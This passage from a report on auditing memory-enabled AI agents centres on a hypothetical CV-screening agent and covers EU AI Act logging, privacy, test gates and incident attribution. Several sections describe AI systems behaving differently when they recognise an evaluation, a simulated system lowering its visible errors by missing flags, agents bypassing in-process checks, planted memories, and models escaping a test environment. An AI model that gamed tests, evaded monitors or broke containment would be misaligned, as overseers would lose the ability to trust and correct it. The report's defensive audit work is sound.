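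*AUDITA* (2026) gives some idea of what an investigator loses when replay is impossible. Its method partly relies on re-running failures. On 184 old logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of the method identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, while language models that only read the logs did so between 41% and 51% of the time.

### Where the trail can break

Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, September 2026) says that MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. MCP's July release did let companies control centrally which agents may connect to which systems.

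With that control, the employer could prove that its CV agent had permission to read the applicant database. But to find out what the agent read before a particular ranking, an auditor might have to match the agent's log with the database's log by time, which is unreliable if several rankings run at once. The employer can avoid this by having its harness number each task and asking its tool suppliers to include that number in their logs.

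### Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a CV-screening agent, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

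Article 12's logging requirement applies to any high-risk agent, so Chu goes too far in stating that the Act doesn't mandate logging of agents' actions. But Chu is right that the Act doesn't require enough detail to reconstruct a chain of tool calls. Article 12 doesn't mention memory either, though its first purpose, which includes identifying substantial modifications, is a strong argument for logging it. If accumulated memory can amount to a substantial modification, a log that omits memory writes can't help anyone identify it.

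Article 19 requires providers to keep their logs for at least six months, as Article 26 requires of deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

### The two logging standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1 should eventually supply more detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard contains the technical specification, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. Like EN 18286, the European standard will give providers a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

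The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), is meant to describe common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model for use with a risk management system, according to its abstract. The abstract doesn't mention memory. National bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. It reached the final-draft stage in the spring and was still at that stage in a September listing.

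The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. The version at enquiry covers only logging, though in January the working draft also covered transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. The free sample doesn't mention agent memory, and it ends before the detailed list of events to log.

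Several passages in that sample could still apply to memory. CEN defines an event as a change of state "of any type", which would include a memory write. An expected change that doesn't happen also counts, so a missing approval could be an event. The table of contents lists a clause on events that indicate a possible substantial modification. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says the draft distinguishes internal changes, such as changes in data, from external ones, such as different users. The career-gap instruction involves both, since it is data inside the system that came from its users.

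The draft's most helpful passage is its definition of traceability, which requires logs that let an authority or provider verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". In April, the CV agent had the same weights and code as the version its supplier sold, but its memory also contained an instruction to mark down carers. An authority couldn't tell whether the agent still conformed without knowing what was in that memory. CEN could remove any doubt by adding memory writes and retrievals to the list of events.

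The draft also links log retention to the type of harm. If a harm could be irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it. An applicant who loses a job because of the career-gap instruction may not find out for a year, if ever.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everyone's data

Privacy law, however, favors keeping fewer records. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which lists measures including separate memories, strict retention periods, cleaning stored data and selectively keeping no logs. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* adds that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to an agent's memories and logs, and that excessive logging creates its own risks.

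The same AEPD guidance lists traceability and repeatability among its measures, so the AEPD isn't against audit trails. APD's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* points out that an organisation needs traceability to comply with an erasure request. If an applicant asks the employer to delete a recruiter's remark, the employer has to find every copy, including any in the logs.

The right to erasure has exceptions. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, an organisation may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. The employer could rely on this to keep the records of a disputed ranking, but would have trouble justifying an indefinite archive of every remark about every applicant.

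One solution is to keep only a hash of each remark in the log and store the words separately. The chain in the earlier example contains the recruiter's words, so deleting them would break it. If entry 1 contained a hash instead, the employer could delete the words without breaking the chain. An auditor could still confirm that R-07 made a correction on 10 February and that the clean-up routine used it, but couldn't find out what R-07 had written.

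Hashing doesn't make data anonymous. Someone with a list of applicants could hash each name and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. That makes guessing much harder, but as long as the employer has the key and can link a hash to a person, it should treat the hash as personal data.

Pseudonyms preserve more of the meaning. Letslaw, a Spanish law firm, includes pseudonymised records among the measures in the guidance. The employer can easily replace an applicant's name with a code, but free text such as "back from maternity leave, used to run our Leeds branch" still identifies her. The employer could ask recruiters to choose a reason from a list, and store "employment gap, 24 months" instead of the remark. An auditor could then see what the agent learned, and choosing from a list might make a recruiter reconsider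 the reason. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR, so the employer would need a deletion date for it too.

The employer could also keep the original text in an archive that only an auditor or a lawyer handling a claim may open. Shah and Kathrotia recommend such an archive, with access controls or encryption. They also want organisations to keep the original text for as long as they keep any memory that depends on it, which helps auditors but can conflict with strict retention periods.

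Snapshots are harder to reconcile with erasure, since a copy that nobody can alter will still contain a remark that the employer has deleted from the live memory. The employer could encrypt each applicant's entries with a separate key and destroy that key when the applicant asks for erasure, which would make the entries unreadable without changing the snapshot. Losing one remark would hardly affect a replay of the April ranking, because the agent had retrieved the merged instruction, which contains no personal data. Losing the applicants' CVs would matter much more, because the employer could no longer repeat that ranking. It could still run the paired-CV test on the snapshot, since those CVs are artificial.

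Some privacy measures still allow an employer to keep audit records. NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* reports advice to use a "no log" or zero-retention policy for components such as the language model when an agent serves several purposes. The model supplier would then keep no copy of the CVs, but the employer's harness could still write its own records. The employer would have to look after those records carefully, because nobody else would have a copy.

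The best compromise is probably to keep a memory only as long as the evidence for it. Suppose the employer keeps recruiters' corrections for twelve months. When the four corrections behind item 14,530 expire, the agent would have to delete that instruction too, unless someone reapproved it and recorded a reason that mentions no applicant. The agent would lose some useful preferences, and renewing the rest would take staff time. But the employer would never use an instruction that nobody could explain, and the person asked to renew "rank applicants with unexplained career gaps lower" would have a good opportunity to delete it.

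## How can changes be tested and approved while an agent keeps learning?

An organisation can hold new memory entries back, test them together on a copy of the agent, and release the batch if the results are good enough. This slows the agent's learning and still misses some kinds of harm, but no organisation can test and approve 40,000 memory writes one at a time. A full test for rare harmful actions takes hundreds of trials, so a buyer can reasonably ask for one every month or quarter, but not after every correction.

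### Why a ticket for every write doesn't work

In change control, people propose a change, test it, approve it, record it and, if necessary, reverse it. This suits software that changes in releases. The hypothetical employer handled 300 changes this way in six months. If each change took an hour of staff time, handling all 40,000 memory writes the same way would require about 44 full-time staff for those six months.

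An approval applies only to the version that somebody tested. If testing the CV-screening agent takes a day, the agent makes about 220 more writes in the meantime, and the approved version is no longer the one ranking applicants. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes the same difficulty in lending. Supervisors expect a versioned object with an owner, a test result and an approval, but an agent that continually rewrites itself provides none of these. Even if a supplier has assessed some kinds of change in advance for legal purposes, someone still has to check that the agent's writes are limited to those kinds.

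### From read-only memory to free writing

The employer has five broad options, listed here from the strictest to the loosest.

An agent with read-only memory can consult what it has stored but can't add to it. Staff update the contents through ordinary releases, so the existing ticket system can handle the changes. The employer loses much of what it paid for, because a recruiter's correction in March has no effect until, say, the June release. Any mistake already in the memory also stays there. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested a model on 300 cases in which a stored claim contradicted the evidence in front of it. The claim misled the model in 91.7% of cases when software inserted it word for word, and in none when the model had no memory.

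The agent can keep learning if a person approves each write to its memory, but someone then has to read about 220 entries a day, which takes nearly four hours at a minute each. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) raises the same concern as NIST, that people may approve requests without reading them. It calls for a separate set of rules to decide when a person must approve something and what that person sees. The reviewer also shouldn't be one of the recruiters who wrote the notes.

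Automated screening takes much less time. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a language model rates five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports a proposed entry. The software stores the entry only if the average is at least 0.7. In tests on two sets of real conversations, where half the test facts were false, this cut the false share of stored facts to 34.1% in the first set and 36.7% in the second. But it kept only 58% of the true facts in the first set and 93% in the second. The five ratings took about a third of a second per entry on the researchers' hardware, so screening 40,000 writes would take three to four hours of computing.

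This kind of screening wouldn't stop the career-gap problem, because the recruiter's remark about two years out of work was true. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a screener that scores proposed memories on several criteria. Zhang and Li describe its aim as usefulness and point out that a false fact can be just as new and relevant as a true one. An unfair rule can also be useful to a recruiter, so the employer would need a separate check for unfairness.

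Software can also screen a memory when the agent is about to use it. In Liu and Ding's example, the fact that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013 is useful if the user asks how to buy bitcoin, but irrelevant if the user wants help with a CV. Their two filters select which memories the model can see for each question. The filters lowered the overall failure rate on a benchmark by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points, but the model failed more often to use preferences it should have followed, by 7.6 and 5.3 points. Such a filter could keep a remark about vacancy 94 from affecting vacancy 118.

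Under batched promotion, new entries wait in a separate store that the live agent can't read. Each week, the employer could copy the agent, add the week's 1,540 or so entries to the copy and test it. One person then approves or rejects the batch. Auditors get a version, a test result and an approval, but recruiters may wait a week for their corrections to take effect. The employer can reduce this delay by applying each correction immediately to the vacancy it was made for and holding it back from all others. If a batch fails, the employer can test half the entries, then half of the failing half, and so on, to find a single bad entry in about 11 rounds. This doesn't work if several entries cause the problem together.

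The loosest option is to let the agent write to its memory freely, with alarms for behavioural drift and a way to roll the memory back. This takes little day-to-day effort and suits preferences such as date formats, where mistakes are easy to fix. But an alarm goes off only after the agent's behaviour has changed, and that can happen quickly, as it did in Shao and colleagues' simulation. Rolling back the CV agent's memory wouldn't help the carers the employer had already rejected.

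### An admission gate in simulated lending

Akhtyamov measured the effects of requiring every proposed change to a simulated lending system to pass a test before it takes effect. The model weights stayed fixed, and the system could change only its harness, which here means its instruction text, the logic of its tool calls and the way its checks fit together. Each change is therefore a text edit that a reviewer can read, trace to a cause and reverse. The system can't learn anything that such edits can't express, but Akhtyamov considers this limitation worth accepting in regulated work.

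The simulated agent decided whether to flag company owners whose names turned up in a search, for example in negative press coverage. At first, it had to flag those with a relevant match and a stake of at least 25%. Partway through, a supervisor reinterpreted the rule by raising the ownership threshold, narrowing the kinds of match that counted, or changing how to calculate stakes held through chains of companies. The old check then flagged too many people, and the system had to repair it. Each reinterpretation had three degrees of severity, and each degree had ten random variations, giving 90 runs of 23,000 alerts each.

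One part of the system proposed small edits, such as a higher threshold. After three cycles without an accepted edit for the same kind of error, another part tried replacing the whole check with one from a library. The gate compared the old and new versions on stored cases, with correct answers based on the new rule. It admitted a change only if both of these conditions held:

ĝ − 1.96 × √v > 0

r ≤ 0.005

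Here ĝ = (b − c)/n is the reduction in the kind of error that prompted the change, where n is the number of cases in which that error is possible, b is the number that only the old version gets wrong, and c is the number that only the new version gets wrong. The variance of ĝ is v = (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³, so the first condition requires a statistically significant improvement. The second allows the change to spoil at most 0.5% of the answers that were right before (r).

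In one run, the system proposed to stop flagging people because of an official designation. Among 4,561 cases that it should have cleared, the change removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so ĝ was 283/4,561, or 6.2 percentage points. The margin of error was 0.7 points, and the change met the first condition. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong, so the gate rejected it. The system later found a replacement check that cut false alarms by 26.3 points and made only 0.31% of correct answers wrong.

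| Version of the system | Changes proposed | Changes admitted | Harmful changes admitted | Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Gate using answers from the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| No gate | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |

Given the correct answers, the gate rejected 5,640 changes because they brought no significant improvement and 1,665 because they made too many right answers wrong. Without the gate, the system accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Simulated analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases, so they saw all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. The system could therefore reduce its visible errors by flagging fewer cases. In one set of ten runs, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, with no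 more false alarms than an ideal system. Similarly, the employer's recruiters read only the top ten CVs, so they don't see good candidates ranked too low.

The gate also rejected correct repairs. When it used answers from the old rule, it rejected every change, including the exact repair 470 times. Even with the right answers, it blocked the correct repair in five of the ten hardest runs, because random errors pushed the number of spoiled answers over the limit. Raising the limit to 1% fixed all ten runs and let no harmful change through.

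For the CV agent, what the gate admits would depend on which answers count as correct. If the employer used recruiters' past decisions as the correct answers, the gate could admit the career-gap instruction because it makes the agent agree with the recruiters more often. The employer should have someone else set the answers, and add the two-place limit for career gaps as a third condition.

The gate recorded every decision in a hash-chained log before a change took effect. Akhtyamov reports that all 540 logs, with 43,814 records, passed verification, but the paper's comparison with the EU AI Act refers to 90 verified logs. Those 90 are probably from the complete system, since six versions of the system ran 90 times each.

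Akhtyamov acknowledges the study's limits. Neither the agent nor the program proposing changes was a language model, and the program chose from a fixed library of edits that already contained the right repair. All the data were synthetic, only one check changed at a time, and the data contained no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. No person approved the changes, and no supervisor reviewed the logs. The finding of zero harmful changes is also weak evidence, because Akhtyamov drew the audit cases and the gate's own cases alternately from the same history. The study is good evidence for testing for errors that staff don't normally see, but it provides little evidence about how a gate would handle free text such as "rank applicants with unexplained career gaps lower".

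### Rules that software can enforce

A gate needs rules for deciding which changes to stop. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes writing an agent's rules in JSON, a text format that both people and programs can read. A card has ten sections, including ones for logging, performance limits and managing changes to the card. Each rule names the actor, the action, what it affects and the conditions, followed by one of three effects: `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`.

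In Mavračić's banking example, an agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70 and the other security checks are clear. It needs approval for a first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee, and it must refuse if there is a sanctions-list match. None of the three rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk first payment of 500. The full card may include a rule that does, but the automatic checks Mavračić describes don't test for such gaps. A buyer should ask what the agent does when no rule applies.

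The same format could control what the CV agent stores.

| Proposed memory write | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preference about presentation | Affects only layout or wording | `allow` |
| Correction to a ranking | The agent will use it only for the same vacancy | `allow` |
| Standing instruction about ranking | Applies to more than one vacancy | `require_escalation`: hold for the next tested batch |
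| Any entry | Mentions an applicant's health, pregnancy or family | `deny` |

The third rule would have held back the career-gap instruction on 12 March. Every edit to a Policy Card creates a new version that needs fresh approval, but the employer might change these rules only a few times a year. It can therefore use ordinary change control for the rules and let software apply them to the 40,000 writes.

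Applying the conditions is the difficult part. Software can compare a payment with 2,000 exactly, but deciding whether a note is about ranking takes judgement, probably by another language model that will sometimes be wrong. Mavračić suggests that either separate software or the agent itself could enforce the card. Separate software is the better choice because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, an agent that can write code could bypass checks that run inside its own process. Mavračić gives worked examples from banking, medicine and defence, but doesn't measure how reliably agents follow their cards.

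### How many trials does a re-test take?

Suppose the agent took a harmful action in 1% of trials at purchase, and the buyer wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. The number of trials needed before the change, and again after it, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, z₂ is 0.84. So

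n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

Common versions of the formula give slightly different results, and 770 is a safe round figure. The buyer would expect about eight harmful actions in the first 770 trials and 23 in the second 770. The number of trials needed depends heavily on the size of the rise in harmful actions.

| Rise in harmful actions | Trials before, and as many after |
|---|---|
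| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 3% | about 770 |
| 1% to 5% | about 280 |
| 10% to 30% | about 60 |

The buyer can run the first 770 trials at purchase and reuse the results as the baseline. Testing after every memory write would still take about 169,000 trials a day. A weekly test would take 40,000 trials a year, and a monthly one about 9,200. If a person needed two minutes to judge each result, judging a single test would take 26 hours. A monthly test is realistic if software does most of the judging, and a quarterly one if people do. The buyer can ask for an extra test when the supplier swaps the model.

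Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Even if nothing had changed, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level would have up to a 46% chance of raising at least one alarm. A stricter significance level would fix this but raise the number of trials to about 1,340 per test. Repeating a test that has raised an alarm usually takes fewer trials. The trials should also use different cases, because 770 runs of the same CV show only how the agent handles that CV.

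The paired-CV test needs far fewer test cases because it measures how far each applicant moves instead of counting rare events. If the career-gap penalty varies between pairs with a standard deviation of six places, testing forty pairs at purchase and forty later would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about four places in the average penalty. The employer could run that test every week, and a twenty-place drop would be obvious.

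### Harmless entries that add up

Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. The agent may have permission for both steps, but together they can leak confidential data. Memory writes can combine in a similar way. One recruiter might tell the CV agent to favour recent experience, another to look for people who can start at once, and a third to check employment dates first. None of these notes mentions career gaps, but together they could cause the agent to rank carers lower.

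A reviewer or screener that reads one entry at a time would probably approve all three. Checking every pair isn't practical either, since 40,000 entries make about 800 million pairs. The employer is more likely to find the problem by testing each batch with the whole memory in place, although this works only for harms the test measures.

### Undoing what the agent has learned

Suppose the employer discovers the career-gap instruction on 14 April. Deleting the four corrections that were merged into it would not remove the instruction, and searching for other bad entries may not help either. Liu and Ding cite research on deliberate attacks in which summarising toxic content hid it from an automatic classifier, and attempts to clean the stored summaries failed.

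Restoring the snapshot from the night before the routine wrote the instruction would remove it, but would also erase about 7,300 later writes, many of them useful. If the log links each entry to its sources, software can instead start from that snapshot and replay the later writes, leaving out only the instruction and anything derived from it.

The repair may not remove all of the instruction's effects. For a month, recruiters saw fewer carers near the top of the list and corrected the rankings they were shown, so their corrections may reflect the instruction even if the log doesn't link them to it. The employer should repeat the paired-CV test after the repair and, if the penalty persists, discard those corrections as well.

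### When the model recognises a test

All these checks assume that the agent behaves in a test as it does at work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, has found reasons to doubt this. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

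A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally. But in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to suggest that this suspicion had influenced a choice the model made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

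Other experiments suggest that testing can change an agent's behavior in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment that tempted models to cheat. When the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects.

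The employer should therefore hide both the test and its purpose. Two nearly identical CVs side by side would reveal the purpose, so each should go into a separate run, among realistic CVs and with the usual instructions. The employer should test a copy of the agent with memory writing switched off, then delete the copy. Otherwise the agent could store what it saw, and 770 trials would give it many chances to learn what a test looks like.

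It also helps to compare the test results with live rankings, for instance by tracking how many real applicants with career gaps reach the top ten. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the agent had recognised the test, because real applicants differ in many other ways. But if carers did well in the test and almost never reached the top ten in live rankings, the employer would have good reason to stop promoting new entries until it knew why.

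## How can harm be traced to a memory, a model, a supplier or a user?

An investigator can often find the cause of a harmful action by running the agent again with one thing changed. Who is responsible for the harm is a separate question, because a recruiter, an employer and a supplier may each have done something that was necessary for it to happen. EU law only partly answers that question. The duty to report serious incidents probably won't apply to CV screening until December 2027, and the new product liability rules don't cover discrimination.

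### Changing one thing at a time

Incident attribution means establishing which component, input or party caused a harmful action. The most reliable method is counterfactual. The investigator replays the agent from a snapshot, changes one thing and compares how often the harm recurs. For an item m in a memory M, the effect is

effect of m = P(harm | M) − P(harm | M without m)

where P is the share of replays that end in harm.

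In the CV example, the carer the agent ranked 31st in April has complained. The investigator runs 100 replays for each change and counts a replay as harmful if the carer ranks below 20th. The rates are invented.

| What the investigator changes | Harmful replays out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 |
| Removes the career-gap instruction | 6 |
| Removes an unrelated note about date formats | 97 |
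| Uses another model with the same memory | 95 |
| Rebuilds the memory with the clean-up routine switched off | 8 |
| Rebuilds the memory without the recruiters' four corrections | 5 |

Removing the instruction cuts the rate by 92 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points. Removing the note about date formats barely changes the rate, so the drop doesn't come from shortening the context. The other model ranks the carer just as low, so the employer can't blame the ranking on a quirk of the model it bought.

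The harm also nearly disappears if either the supplier's clean-up routine or the recruiters' corrections are removed. The drops for the instruction, the routine and the corrections add up to 275 points, so they are not shares of the blame.

### Two notes that act together

Suppose another agent has no career-gap instruction but has stored two harmless-looking notes, "favour recent experience" and "check employment dates first". The investigator tries every combination of the two.

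| Notes in memory | Harmful replays |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Only "favour recent experience" | 10% |
| Only "check employment dates first" | 10% |
| Both | 80% |

Together, the two notes raise the rate by 70 points, but neither has any effect alone. Removing one note at a time would therefore attribute all 70 points to each, while adding one at a time to an empty memory would attribute none to either. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each note's contribution over the orders in which the notes could arrive. Each note adds 0 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so each gets 35.

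Shah (2026) tested this method in *Causal Agent Replay* on an artificial case in which two steps caused a failure only together. The method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. Shah validated it only on artificial cases with known answers.

Duplicate notes can hide the source of a harm. If twenty notes all tell the agent to mark down career gaps, an investigator who removes them one at a time will clear all twenty, because the other nineteen still give the same instruction. It is better to remove every note on the topic first and then narrow the search. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since twelve retrieved notes have 4,096 combinations, which would take about 410,000 replays at 100 each. Shah's software therefore tests a random sample of orders.

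*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) searched for memories that attackers had planted by replaying each harmful event with one retrieved memory removed at a time. It combined the results with a check for memories that contradicted similar ones to score the memories. Deleting the worst-scoring memories cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 70% to zero in question answering and from 83.3% to zero in a test of a reasoning agent. Deleting the same number at random didn't help.

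Those results are impressive, but attackers had planted 15% to 20% of the memories, whereas only 0.05% of writes in the CV example were harmful. Tan and colleagues also warn that removing a single memory may work less well when several memories support the harm. The check for contradictions might not help the employer either, because its recruiters' notes about career gaps agree with one another.

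### Is the replay faithful?

An incomplete snapshot can mislead an investigator even if all its copies behave alike. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored copies of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. The copies had identical hashes and matched one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every mismatch.

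That test involved no language model, and its final results were the same despite the mismatches, so it doesn't show that such errors change an agent's decisions. But it does show why the employer should compare unaltered replays with the ranking in its log, since comparing the replays only with one another could hide an error they share. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure to report how well the replay matched.

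Deleting a note can also cause the search to return another in its place. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote the suspect memory, removing the harmful instruction and keeping the harmless facts. For the CV agent, a neutral version of the instruction might be "note the dates of each job". *DriftGuard* ran each comparison three times and took the majority result.

### Reading the log instead

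Replays take time and money, so developers often use a language model to find the faulty step in the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. According to Shah, the best early methods found the right step only about 14% of the time.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same benchmark. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a second benchmark from 220 failures and varied how much of the record the investigating model could see.

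| Test | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, short runs (best scores) | 67% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long runs (best scores) | 82% | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and replay | 67% | 33% |

A method that identifies the right step a third to half of the time can help an engineer decide where to look first, but it is far too unreliable to decide who pays compensation. Chen and colleagues also found that a fuller record helped more than adding replay did, though their replay method only checked candidates that a model had already picked from the record.

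Tracing harm is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as the cause. Chen and colleagues' expert annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on which step was faulty, where 1 is perfect agreement. Under their rules, a later checker who should have caught the error is also to blame if the checker could still have prevented the failure. By that rule, the cause of the April ranking might be the recruiter who approved the shortlist. The benchmark's correct answers therefore already include a judgement about responsibility.

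Reading the memories isn't enough either. Pan and colleagues describe a booking agent with one suspicious-looking but harmless note and one routine-looking note that led it to send payments to an attacker. They trained a small model on the results of replays, then compared it with leading models that simply judged the memories. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, the trained model found 55% to 73% of the harmful ones when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5, the best of the leading models, found 40% to 56%. An employer could use such a trained model to choose which notes to replay first.

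Even a capable model can follow a bad memory against its own reasoning. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory falsely linked Tuesdays with doubling a total. Its reasoning identified 61 as the correct answer, but it still answered 122. Someone who saw only the answer might have blamed the model's arithmetic.

### A real incident with memory among the suspects

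Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. They separate system factors, such as training and the surrounding software, from contextual factors, such as the task and the information the agent receives. Their third category is cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

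In the CV example, the clean-up routine is a system factor and the recruiters' remarks are contextual. The cognitive error is applying remarks about one vacancy to all the others. The scheme is useful because each factor may need a different remedy. The supplier can change the routine, and the employer can retrain its recruiters.

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep complete activity logs for an initial period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days. A supplier that kept logs for only 30 days would have deleted the record of the March merge three days before the April ranking.

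On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback and memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had far better access to the evidence than any outsider, yet it said publicly only that the changes "may have played a part".

That case shows how hard it is to separate causes that act together, but it involved an update to a model used by millions of people, and OpenAI didn't trace the problem to any one stored note. No public investigation appears to have traced real harm to a particular item in an agent's memory.

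### Reporting a serious incident under Article 73

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened, within the deadlines set by *Article 73*. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An agent that marks down carers could cause such an incident if the result is unlawful sex discrimination.

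| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware |
| A person's death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider may send an incomplete report first, so it doesn't have to finish its replays before reporting. It also doesn't need to know which memory was responsible, because the required link is between the incident and the system as a whole.

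The two-day limit could apply even to CV screening, because it covers widespread infringements, which are roughly breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states. If the supplier's routine produced the same rule at customers across Europe, the supplier might have two days to report it.

An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty.

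Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is especially important for agents with persistent memory because they keep altering themselves while in use. Deleting the career-gap instruction to see what happens would also be such an alteration. The safest order is to stop the agent, take a snapshot, inform the authority and experiment only on copies. The rule applies to the provider, but an employer that hurriedly deletes the instruction could destroy the same evidence.

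The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out that September and describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives 7 November 2025 as the deadline for comments. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

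### What providers must report before December 2027

The online edition of Article 73 gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so the supplier of a CV agent probably has nothing to report under it until December 2027. If the agent falls within the grace period for older systems, the reporting duty may not apply even after that date. Until it does, an applicant's complaint is more likely than an official report to reveal the problem.

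Article 55 of the EU AI Act already separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

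By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk. Yet this duty would hardly help the carer, because the model followed the stored instruction and the model's provider may never learn that the instruction existed.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

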